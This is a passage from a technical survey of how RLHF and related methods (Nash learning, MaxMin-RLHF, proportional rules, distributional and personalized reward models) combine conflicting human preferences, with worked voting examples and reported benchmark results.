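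This guarantee concerns the labels in the dataset, and one person's label is a poor guide to what most people want. If a different random rater judges each pair in the 51/49 example, A will win both its comparisons only 26% of the time (0.51 × 0.51). B will win both of its comparisons 49% of the time, and the remaining 25% of datasets will contain a cycle that leaves all three responses tied. The reward model will accurately reflect the labels in every case, but it will usually fail to rank the majority's choice first. The problem shrinks with larger majorities. If 90% of raters preferred A in each of its comparisons, A would come first 81% of the time.

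The proof also lets every response have its own score, but a real reward model learns from many prompts at once, so it effectively averages different raters' labels on similar pairs. If half the raters prefer long answers about necklaces and half prefer short ones, the dataset will contain both kinds of label even though no pair has more than one label. The model may then behave more like the Borda count than the Copeland rule.

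Majority rule and the Borda count always choose the same winner when there are only two responses. They also give the same ranking whenever the population's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, because the response with the higher score then wins the head-to-head vote and has the higher Borda count. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that RLHF can come close to the highest possible average benefit if the responses in the training data resemble those the model gave before RLHF. Measuring how often the Borda and majority rankings differ on real chatbot responses requires several responses to the same prompt, with many raters judging each pair.

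## Other rules for combining conflicting preferences

Developers who do not want the Borda count's compromises can combine the same labels by another rule. Take again the 51 raters who rank three responses A, B, C and the 49 who rank them B, C, A. Suppose each rater gets a benefit of 2 from their first choice, 1 from their second and 0 from their last. Leaving aside the penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point, four rules give these results:

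| Rule | Responses given | Benefit to the 51 | Benefit to the 49 | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Always B | 1 | 2 | 1.49 |
| Nash learning | Always A | 2 | 0 | 1.02 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | A one third of the time, B two thirds | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Proportional rule | A 51% of the time, B 49% | 1.51 | 0.98 | 1.25 |

Standard RLHF has the highest average here because the benefits are evenly spaced, like the points in a Borda count. If the 51 got nothing from their second choice, always giving A would have the higher average, 1.02 compared with 0.98.

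### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, does not give each response a score. The developer trains a preference model to predict the probability that a random rater prefers one response to another, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

Here P(π preferred to π′) is the chance that a rater prefers a response from π to one from π′. We can treat this as a game in which two players each pick a policy and the rater decides who wins. The rules are the same for both players, so each can find a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. When both play such policies, they are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by switching.

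Social choice theorists had already studied the same solution as a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which assigns each candidate a probability instead of picking a single winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that Nash learning leads to a maximal lottery when there is no penalty for changing the policy. The lottery always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, so Nash learning always gives A in the 51/49 example. In the three-rater cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it gives each response a third of the time. Any other mix would lose to some policy. For example, a policy that always gave C would beat one that gave A more often than B.

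Liu and colleagues prove that, if no vote is tied, Nash learning mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner, and that it then mixes at least three. They see this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. But it helps a minority only when the majority preferences are cyclic. If 51% of annotators agree on a favorite, Nash learning gives only that response, whatever the other 49% prefer.

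Maximal lotteries handle exact duplicates better than the Borda count does. If the cycle contained two copies of B, they would split B's one-third probability. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates can still change the lottery, however similar they are.

With a handful of responses, a standard optimization method called linear programming finds the lottery directly. A language model can write far too many responses for that, so developers use self-play. The version in *Jackpot!* works as follows:

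1. Sample several responses from the current policy.
2. Reward each response with its average probability of beating the others.
3. Use reinforcement learning to make responses with high rewards more likely.
4. Repeat, and use an even mix of the policies from every round.

The reward in step 2 is a Borda score, but the opponents come from the current policy, so they change during training. In the 51/49 example, a policy that starts by giving all three responses equally often first shifts toward B, because B always beats C. That advantage shrinks as C becomes rare. Once C makes up less than 2% of responses, A has the higher reward and starts to replace B.

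*Jackpot!* tested this on a small Gemma 2 model that had to name its favorite color, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. In a population where three of five people ranked blue first but red had the highest Borda score, RLHF produced a model that nearly always said red, and self-play produced one that nearly always said blue. Removing green switched the RLHF model's answer to blue and left the self-play model's unchanged. When the preferences were cyclic, the self-play model named each color about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled arbitrarily on green. Self-play therefore finds the intended answer when there are three options, which is much easier than finding it among all possible paragraphs.

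*Jackpot!* cites some evidence from real text in two earlier summarization studies, where Nash learning and a related method did better than RLHF. Both studies used PaLM 2, an older language model, as the judge, so they do not show how people with minority preferences would have rated the summaries.

In practice, Nash learning also penalizes moving away from the starting policy, which has a large effect when majorities are narrow. Suppose the starting policy gives A, B and C equally often. With a penalty strength of 0.01, the equilibrium in the 51/49 example gives A 73% of the time and B 27%. With a strength of 0.1, it gives B 50% of the time and A 47%. The two-point margin between A and B is too small to outweigh the penalty, but the penalty does much less to preserve C's share, because C always loses to B.

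### Preference models that can represent cycles

Nash learning needs a preference model that can represent cycles. The simplest kind takes two responses as input and predicts which one a rater will prefer. Comparing every pair takes a lot of compute, since 100 responses form 4,950 pairs. The prediction can also change when the two responses swap places.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that reads each response once and turns it into a list of numbers. In the smallest version, each response gets two numbers, and the model compares A = (a₁, a₂) with B = (b₁, b₂) by calculating

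log-odds that a rater prefers A to B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

If the second number is always 1, this becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Other values can produce a cycle. For example, three responses spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 each beat the next with a probability of 70% (log-odds of 0.87). Longer lists add more terms of the same form, and with enough terms the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

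The researchers built artificial cycles from UltraFeedback, the dataset with AI-generated labels. The general model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley–Terry models got 50% to 63% right. A single score can get at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right. The general model also did better on RewardBench, a test of reward models. When both were built on a model with 2 billion parameters, it scored 82.3% and Bradley–Terry scored 74.9%. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. These are the general model's best results from four list lengths, though even the shortest list beat Bradley–Terry. But RewardBench counts one response in each pair as correct and contains no cycles, so the improvement there must come from something other than handling cycles, perhaps the general model's extra flexibility.

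That advantage mostly disappeared on RewardBench 2, a harder test in which the model usually has to pick the best of four responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) compared three kinds of model, with two list lengths for the models that use lists:

| Preference model | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model | 55.3% and 56.4% | 70.1% and 69.7% |
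| Ordinary score plus cyclic part | 57.6% and 57.1% | 71.0% and 70.7% |

The third model adds an ordinary reward to the general model's formula:

log-odds that a rater prefers A to B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part

The combined model addresses a weakness of the general model, which cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. When the general model uses two numbers per response, a response beats only the points on one side of a line through the center of the circle, so it can never beat all three responses spaced evenly around the circle. In the combined model, a response with a high enough ordinary reward can beat all three.

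The combined model outperforms Bradley–Terry by less than two percentage points, and its best 8-billion-parameter version did worse at mathematics, scoring 60.1% compared with 64.5%. Removing parts of the design sometimes raised the overall score, once to 71.3%, so differences this small may depend on incidental choices. A check on one trained model also suggested that its cyclic part had learned some of the ordinary ranking, so the two parts are not cleanly separated.

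The effect on chatbots is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model using each kind of preference model and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the chatbots' responses with its own. Chatbots trained with the general preference model won more often in all 12 comparisons, but they also wrote more, in one case 65% more. After a correction for length, they did worse in 10 of the 12. The combined model did better on the Arena-Hard benchmark, where a chatbot trained with it won 46.8% of the time, compared with 40.9% for one trained with Bradley–Terry, though part of the gain came from a new training schedule that gradually introduced the cyclic part.

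None of these tests used cycles from human raters. Since it is unclear how often people's judgments of chatbot responses form cycles, it is also unclear how much users would gain from a model that can represent them.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Nash learning can leave a large minority with its last choice. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, instead maximizes the average benefit to whichever group does worst:

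maximize over π the minimum over groups g of the average benefit to g

In the 51/49 example, always giving A leaves the 49 with nothing, and always giving C leaves the 51 with nothing. B is the best single response because the worse-off group still gets 1. Mixing in A can raise that minimum. If the policy gives A with probability p and B otherwise, the 51 get an average of 1 + p and the 49 get 2 − 2p. At p = 1/3, both groups get 4/3. Compared with always giving B, this mix lowers the overall average from 1.49 to 1.33.

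The developer has to find the groups first. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual approach as sorting raters by demographics or by patterns in their choices, then fitting a reward model to each group. Demographics are unpromising because traits explained little of the variation in PluriHarms. To sort raters by their choices, a developer can start with a rough grouping, fit a reward model to each group, move each rater to the group whose model best predicts their choices, and repeat. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* classifies MaxMin-RLHF as a method that works with hidden preference types like these.

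One label per rater is not enough for this, because a divided population can produce the same labels as an undecided one. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the types under mild conditions. Developers would also have to record which rater gave each label.

The formula also ignores group size. If only one rater in 1,000 had the preferences of the 49, the policy would still give B two thirds of the time, and the other 999 would get 1.33 each instead of 2. A tiny group with unusual tastes can have even more influence. Suppose it gets a benefit of 1 from some response D and nothing from any other, while everyone else gets 2 from A and nothing from D. The policy would then give D two thirds of the time. The formula favors groups that are hard to please, which gives raters a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction. A cluster of careless raters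 could have the same effect if the algorithm mistook it for a group with real preferences. Setting a minimum group size would prevent the worst cases, but would leave people in smaller groups unprotected.

Comparing benefits between groups is also difficult because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so we cannot tell from the labels which group is worse off. Adding 1 to every score of the 49 would change the best mix to two thirds A and one third B. The developer has to choose a zero point for each group, such as its average score under the starting policy, and that choice affects which group is protected.

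Halpern and colleagues also discuss Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits together instead of adding them. It penalizes leaving anyone with very little, but larger groups still count for more. In the 51/49 example it would give B 98% of the time and A 2%.

### Answering in proportion to support

Proportional rules give each response as often as people rank it first. Random dictatorship does this exactly, but it requires knowing people's first choices, which cannot always be inferred from pairwise comparisons. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50 to 50. The same happens in a second population where half rank them B, C, A and half rank them A, C, B, even though half of that population ranks B first and nobody in the first population does.

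Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, estimate the shares from each response's worst result. If only 30% of people prefer a response to some alternative, at most 30% can rank it first. The method finds this upper limit for every response, then gives each response in proportion to its limit:

probability of response y = u(y) / (sum of u over all responses)

where u(y) is y's lowest win rate against any other response. In the 51/49 example, A's lowest win rate is 51%, B's is 49% and C's is 0%, so the policy gives A 51% of the time and B 49%. In the three-rater cycle, every response has a lowest win rate of one third, so each appears a third of the time.

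The estimates get worse when many responses are close in popularity. Kim and colleagues prove that, with M responses, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee that every group's favorite appears at more than 2/M of its proportional rate. With 20 responses, this limit is 10%.

Under a proportional policy, the response a user gets depends on chance. Each of the 51 has a 51% chance of getting their favorite and otherwise gets their second choice. Each of the 49 has a 49% chance of getting their favorite and otherwise gets the response they like least. Overall, 50% of users get their first choice, slightly fewer than the 51% who would get it if the model always gave A. About a quarter get their last choice, which would never happen if the model always gave B. Someone who asked the same question twice would get two different answers half the time.

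Proportionality is more useful over many requests. Halpern and colleagues mention creative work, where a model that keeps repeating a few popular ideas makes everyone's writing more alike. Proportionality makes less sense for a question about a drug dose, because how often users get a wrong answer should not depend on the share of raters who believe it.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. The table shows how often people preferred a recommendation to a randomly chosen movie, and how often the worst-represented group's favorite appeared, as a share of its proportional rate:

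| Method | Preferred to a random movie | Representation of the worst-represented group |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0% |
| Proportional rule | 59.9% | 49% |

People liked the proportional recommendations considerably less on average because these included less popular favorites. Developers can adjust the method to give more weight to widely supported responses, and at the extreme setting the policy always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. No rule can always pick the Condorcet winner and also guarantee every group some representation.

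Results were less clear for a small language model trained on simulated preferences between writing styles. The worst-represented group's rate was 50% with the proportional rule and 38% with ordinary DPO. When the groups differed in the level of expertise they wanted, the rate was 14% with the proportional rule and 13% with DPO. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the responses, which may have blurred the differences. Training with the proportional rule required about as much computation as RLHF and more than DPO.

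### How much average benefit a method can lose

The benefits in these examples are known, but real developers see only people's choices. Distortion measures how much average benefit a method can lose for lack of this information:

distortion = worst case of (best achievable average benefit / average benefit under the method)

A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the best policy, while one with a distortion of 5 might give people only a fifth of the benefit they could have had.

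Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated the distortion of RLHF and Nash learning. They assume that every benefit u lies between 0 and 1 and that each rater follows their own Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(k · [u(A) − u(B)])

The number k measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in benefit. At k = 10, a rater who would benefit 0.3 more from A chooses it 95% of the time. For large k and unlimited comparisons, the results are:

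| Method | Policy free to change | Policy kept near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per rater | At least about k/2 | At least about k/2 |
| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about k and k²/4 | Can grow exponentially with k, or have no limit |

Some loss is unavoidable because a rater who cares a great deal about a choice still casts only one vote. Suppose k = 10 and 4.8% of raters get a benefit of 1 from response A and nothing from the others. The remaining 95.2% get nothing from A and 0.01 from each of the others. The first group always chooses A, while the second is nearly indifferent but leans slightly against it. The effects cancel, so every comparison splits 50 to 50. A's average benefit is five times that of any other response, but the comparisons don't distinguish it from them. If each rater made many comparisons and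 the developer recorded who made them, the first group's consistency would reveal how much they cared.

Nash learning has the lowest possible distortion because no allowed policy wins more than half of its comparisons against it, including the policy with the highest average benefit. If that policy were far better on average, it would have to win more than half. This guarantee covers only the worst case. In the 51/49 example, where each rater always gives the same answer, Nash learning has a lower average benefit than RLHF.

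RLHF's worst results come from a mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the model can give. Take three responses and k = 10:

| | Benefit to 3,999 of 4,000 raters | Benefit to 1 of 4,000 raters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

Suppose C appears in the training data 22,000 times as often as A or B, but the starting policy almost never gives it. The penalty keeps C rare, so the policy effectively chooses between A and B. Nearly everyone prefers A to B, at least slightly. But nearly all the data about A and B come from comparisons with C, and B beats C a little more often than A does because one person in 4,000 strongly favors B. The reward model therefore scores B higher, and RLHF makes the policy give B, even though the average benefit of A is 400 times as large. Nash learning would avoid this mistake because it compares A with B directly.

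The same analysis applies to chatbot leaderboards that fit a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top model on such a leaderboard may be much less useful on average than another model, and that the ranking depends on which models the leaderboard pairs most often.

The 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", meaning that it maximizes average benefit reasonably well. The two papers share an author, Nika Haghtalab, and differ mainly in what they assume about the data. The 2025 paper allows the compared responses to differ from the model's own as much as in the example above, and leaves open how RLHF performs when both come from the same source. The reply focuses on the size of that mismatch and studies RLHF with clipped rewards, which are scores kept within fixed limits. Its favorable conclusion holds when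 the mismatch is small, but even then the general minimum of about k/2 applies, so RLHF can miss much of the possible benefit in the worst case.

Which assumption is more realistic depends on how a developer collects data. InstructGPT's raters compared responses from the model OpenAI was training, which is close to the favorable case. A developer who trains on a public dataset of other models' responses, or who deliberately varies the responses as Meta did for Community Alignment, is closer to the case in which RLHF can fail badly. This developer may need to reweight the comparisons toward responses the model is likely to give.

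## Reward models that represent disagreement

Voting rules settle disagreements, but a developer may also want the reward model to record them. A Bradley–Terry model trained on every label records disagreement only as a smaller gap between two responses' scores, and the gap is the same whether raters are divided or undecided. Because the model gives each response a single score, it cannot distinguish an answer that everyone finds passable from one that half of people love and half hate.

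Even this limited record requires several labels per pair, which most datasets lack. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, filled the gap with a language model, which judged each training pair ten times. They turned the ten verdicts into a margin m, which is 1 if all ten agree and 0 if they split evenly, and trained the reward model with

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

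The method pushes the reward model's scores for two responses further apart when simulated judgments, collected by querying one language model repeatedly, agree. To test it, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The method needs no information about raters, but a language model's repeated judgments may not match how divided people are, and the test relied on three people's estimates of what others would prefer.

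### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. In the mean-and-variance version, Siththaranjan and colleagues give response A a bell curve of scores with mean μ(A) and variance v(A). The predicted preference is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(v(A) + v(B)))

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. If A's mean is one point higher and both variances are 1, the model predicts that 76% of raters will choose A. If both variances are 9, it predicts 59%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of each label. A second version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent a response with many high scores, many low ones and few in between.

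The spread reflects hidden context, such as who judged the pair or which instructions they followed, so it would remain even with unlimited labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize it with r², the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. On HH-RLHF, the mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 when trained on helpfulness labels and 0.77 on harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 when trained on both. The drop revealed the conflict between the two standards, even though the training data did not record which standard produced each label.

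The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer that a chatbot would normally refuse to give. Each test pair contained a safe response and a harmful one. The researchers scored responses both by the average predicted score and by a more cautious score, the 1st percentile of the predicted range.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
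|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article on tools for cutting down a stop sign. The harmful response had a higher mean score than the refusal because it was more helpful, but its scores also had a larger spread. A cautious score, calculated as the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, can reverse the ranking. For example, if the refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the harmful response has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, their cautious scores are about −0.2 and −2.0, so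 the refusal ranks higher.

All of the improvement came from the cautious score. With average scores, both distributional models scored the harmful response higher more often than the standard model did. The experiment compared reward model scores and did not test what a chatbot trained on them would write. The conflict was between two sets of instructions rather than between people with different tastes. When tastes differ, a 1st-percentile score gives great weight to the harshest critics, so an answer that nearly everyone loves could lose to a bland one.

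### Detecting pairs that divide raters

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can identify the pairs of responses on which human raters strongly disagree, and found that standard models did badly. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two responses when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were strongly divided, and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie.

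Their own mean-and-variance model learns from all the labels, including ties and the strength of each preference. It treats a difference of less than half a point between two scores as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training matches the predicted share of each answer to the actual share. This helps to distinguish raters who are indifferent from raters who are divided. For example, when the average difference is zero, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 68% ties and almost no significant preferences, while a standard deviation of 2 gives 20% ties and 45% significant preferences, half in each direction. The model also accounts for the tendency of raters who like one response to like similar ones.

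The researchers measured detection with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random non-divisive pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
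| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each helpfulness score | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Training a Bradley–Terry model on every label did not help it find divisive pairs. Zhang and colleagues' model did better without losing accuracy, but its AUROC was a modest 0.615. About 11% of all MultiPref pairs were strongly divisive. If the model's scores for divisive and non-divisive pairs follow bell curves of equal width, flagging the top 11% would catch about a fifth of the divisive pairs, and four out of five flagged pairs would be false alarms. The test used only 500 pairs, most of them not divisive, so the true AUROC could plausibly be between about 0.53 and 0.70. A developer could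 use such a model to decide which pairs to send to more raters, but not to replace those raters.

### Why anonymous choices are not enough

A wide spread of scores still does not show why people chose differently. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that would all split evenly on a pair if raters had to choose:

| Population | Share choosing A | Same answer when asked twice | Would choose "no preference" if allowed |
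|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer A, half firmly prefer B | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these three populations, no matter how many are collected, but a developer might want to treat them differently by averaging out the wavering in the first, personalizing for the second and asking more questions in the third. Asking the same raters twice identifies the second population and offering a "no preference" option identifies the third, so both are needed to distinguish all three.

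Repeated questions also make it possible to measure lasting differences between raters:

lasting disagreement = disagreement between different raters − disagreement of raters with themselves

If two raters disagree on a pair 40% of the time, and a single rater asked twice gives different answers 15% of the time, lasting differences account for the remaining 25 percentage points. This assumes the second answer does not depend on remembering the first. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, with 512 anonymous labels per pair and up to 64 repeats. MultiPref has four labels per pair, so a developer could estimate lasting disagreement for a type of prompt but not for each pair.

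The second question can be about a different pair. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that two labels from the same person on different pairs can be enough to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people. Suppose each rater chooses between a short and a long answer to two different prompts. If everyone guesses, 25% will choose the short answer both times. If half of them always want short answers and half always want long ones, 50% will. In both cases, anonymous data show only an even split on each prompt. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without information about raters, no method in a broad class that includes most practical ones can reliably recover this variation. Recording which labels came from the same person takes almost no effort.

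Pairwise comparisons may not be enough to identify the groups of raters, because populations with different first choices can still split evenly on every pair. A full ranking from each rater would reveal the difference. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices cannot, in general, identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of at least three responses are needed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues for going beyond pairwise choices. Halpern and colleagues found that two comparisons per rater can be enough, but this depends on further assumptions about the types.

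Mean-and-variance models have an additional problem. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, as does adding ten points to every mean. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, fix the scale by adding two quality thresholds, or anchors. Suppose raters say whether each response is acceptable (a score above 0) and whether it is excellent (above 1). Then

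standard deviation = (1 − 0) / (z₁ − z₂)

where z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard normal curve that match the shares saying "acceptable" and "excellent". If 84% call a response acceptable and 50% call it excellent, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If 69% call it acceptable and 50% excellent, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

In the experiments, the anchor labels came from other AI models rather than human raters. With labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small Llama reward model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. On PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, it scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for Bradley–Terry. When trained on HelpSteer3, it scored slightly higher than Bradley–Terry on PPE-P, 61.4% to 60.9%. Some of the RewardBench gain may come from the additional judgments of a stronger model. Those judgments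 place each response on one side of each threshold, so they contain no direct information about how much people disagree. Anchor labels from several human raters would be a better test.

### Groups, individual raters and juries

If the data show who gave each label, a developer can model the people behind the disagreement. The simplest approach is a mixture model, which assumes a few groups of raters with a separate reward function for each. A method called expectation–maximization finds them much as developers sort raters for MaxMin-RLHF, but it gives each rater a probability of belonging to each group instead of assigning them to one:

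P(rater is in group g) ∝ share of raters in g × product over the rater's labels of σ(r_g(chosen) − r_g(rejected))

The method refits each group's reward function, giving more weight to raters who probably belong to that group. Chidambaram and colleagues used this approach to build a version of DPO.

The number of labels this takes depends on how different the groups are. Suppose two equally large groups choose the short answer 80% and 20% of the time. Someone who chooses it three times in a row has a 98% chance of belonging to the first group, and it takes about four labels on average to be 95% sure of a rater's group. If the rates are 60% and 40%, it takes about 36. These figures assume that the developer already knows each group's tastes and that every label concerns length.

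Rater embeddings represent each rater as a list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input, rather than sorting people into a few groups. Variational preference learning, by Poddar and colleagues (2024), infers these numbers from a few of a person's comparisons and estimates how uncertain the numbers are. PAL, by Chen and colleagues, places responses and each person's ideal point in the same space and predicts that the person will prefer the response nearest that point. It builds each ideal point from a small set of shared ones, so a rater with few labels can benefit from other people's labels.

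Jury learning, which Gordon, Lam and colleagues introduced in 2022, also predicts how individual raters would respond, but lets the developer decide whose predicted judgments to combine. For a question about hate speech, the developer might specify a jury in which half the members belong to the group under attack. The model then predicts each juror's label and reports a combined verdict. This makes explicit the otherwise hidden choice of whose judgments count, but the quality of the verdict depends on how accurately the model predicts each juror's label, and background traits alone predict people's judgments poorly.

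Information about groups can also improve a single policy for everyone. Suppose three types of rater compare responses A and B, and A's reward is higher by 2 for the first two types and lower by 3 for the third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, all three are e^(2 + 2 − 3), or about 2.7, times as likely to agree on A as on B. These odds depend on the sum of the reward gaps, so unanimous labels reflect how strongly each type feels. Shirali and colleagues use this to train a policy to maximize average reward. In a simulation with three types who wanted long, short or medium text, a reward model trained on unanimous labels matched the true average preference on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for a model that ignored the types.

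The method wastes data because it discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any similar method that trains the policy directly must also discard these pairs to find the best policy reliably. A developer can use these pairs by training a reward model for each type and averaging the models' scores, but this requires more training.

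### Results with real people

Zhang and colleagues point out that most studies of personalization before 2025 simulated disagreement. Researchers decided what each group would like and how large it would be. Real preferences are less clear-cut, and few people provide many labels. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) built a benchmark from real users with at least five preference pairs each. The median was 7 pairs per user in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and 22 in PRISM. The Reddit summarization data are a rare exception, and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses 40 raters from that dataset who gave about 3,750 labels each.

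Training a separate reward model for each person barely works when each has given only a few labels. *EXACT* (2026) tested this as a comparison method on ten PRISM users, with about 20 pairs each. The models predicted the users' choices with 50% to 59% accuracy, depending on the underlying language model, while guessing would get 50%. *One Adapts to Any* instead trains a shared starting model that can adjust to a new person after a few examples.

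*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalized chatbots with people who had supplied the training data. The researchers invited PRISM's participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each person talked to four versions of a Llama 3.1 chatbot without knowing which was which: the generic model, one with a description of the person in its prompt, one fine-tuned with DPO on everyone's preferences, and one also fine-tuned on everyone's preferences but given an embedding for each person.

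| Version | First response chosen as best | Rating compared with generic (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Fine-tuned with personal embeddings | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Pooled preferences therefore produced about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personal embeddings added only about 1.5 points, and after full conversations the two fine-tuned versions did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first. One reason may be that the pooled version already adapts to people indirectly, because people with different tastes often ask different questions. The personal gain may also be small because each person had given few labels. Descriptions in the prompt did poorly largely because the responses were shorter. When the researchers adjusted for length, the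 negative effect on people's choices was no longer significant.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's profile. The simulated users largely reproduced the overall ranking of the four versions. But even when GPT-4o read a person's actual conversations, it picked their favorite version only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it held its own conversations, the figure was 32.3%. Newer models may do better, but these results give reason to doubt personalization gains shown only with simulated users, because a simulation can match average preferences while missing what individuals want.

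### What a chatbot can do with disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can respond to a population with differing views.

An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers in one response. It is named after the Overton window, the range of views people consider acceptable in public debate. Asked whether God exists, the model might set out several religious and secular positions. This approach requires no information about the user, only evidence that the question divides people, so a distributional reward model could help a developer decide when to use it. But listing views makes responses longer, and length is a common source of disagreement. A combined answer also can't settle some conflicts, such as whether to provide dangerous instructions, because a response that includes them takes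 a side. For ambiguous requests, the model could ask what the user meant, though scores from AI judges may discourage this. Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses covering several interpretations and 6.94 to requests for clarification.

A steerable model adopts a particular perspective or style when asked. One grieving user could ask for words of faith and another for practical advice. Personalization selects the perspective or style automatically, using what the developer knows or infers about the user. Group models and rater embeddings are most useful for personalization.

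A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of a country's adults support a policy, the model supports it in 60% of its responses. This suits a model that stands in for survey respondents, but an individual who asks for advice gets an answer chosen partly by chance. The method also requires reliable estimates of the share of a defined population that would give each answer. A reward model that predicts a wide range of scores for one response doesn't provide these estimates, because the range doesn't show how many people would choose each alternative.

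### Objections to personalization

Personalization makes little sense if people's choices are mostly random. In the small chatbot retest, participants repeated their preference only 68% of the time. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues used each person's ratings to rank four chatbots, and the top-ranked one matched the person's explicit first choice from the same session in 68.8% of trials. With about 20 labels per person, an embedding can easily pick up noise.

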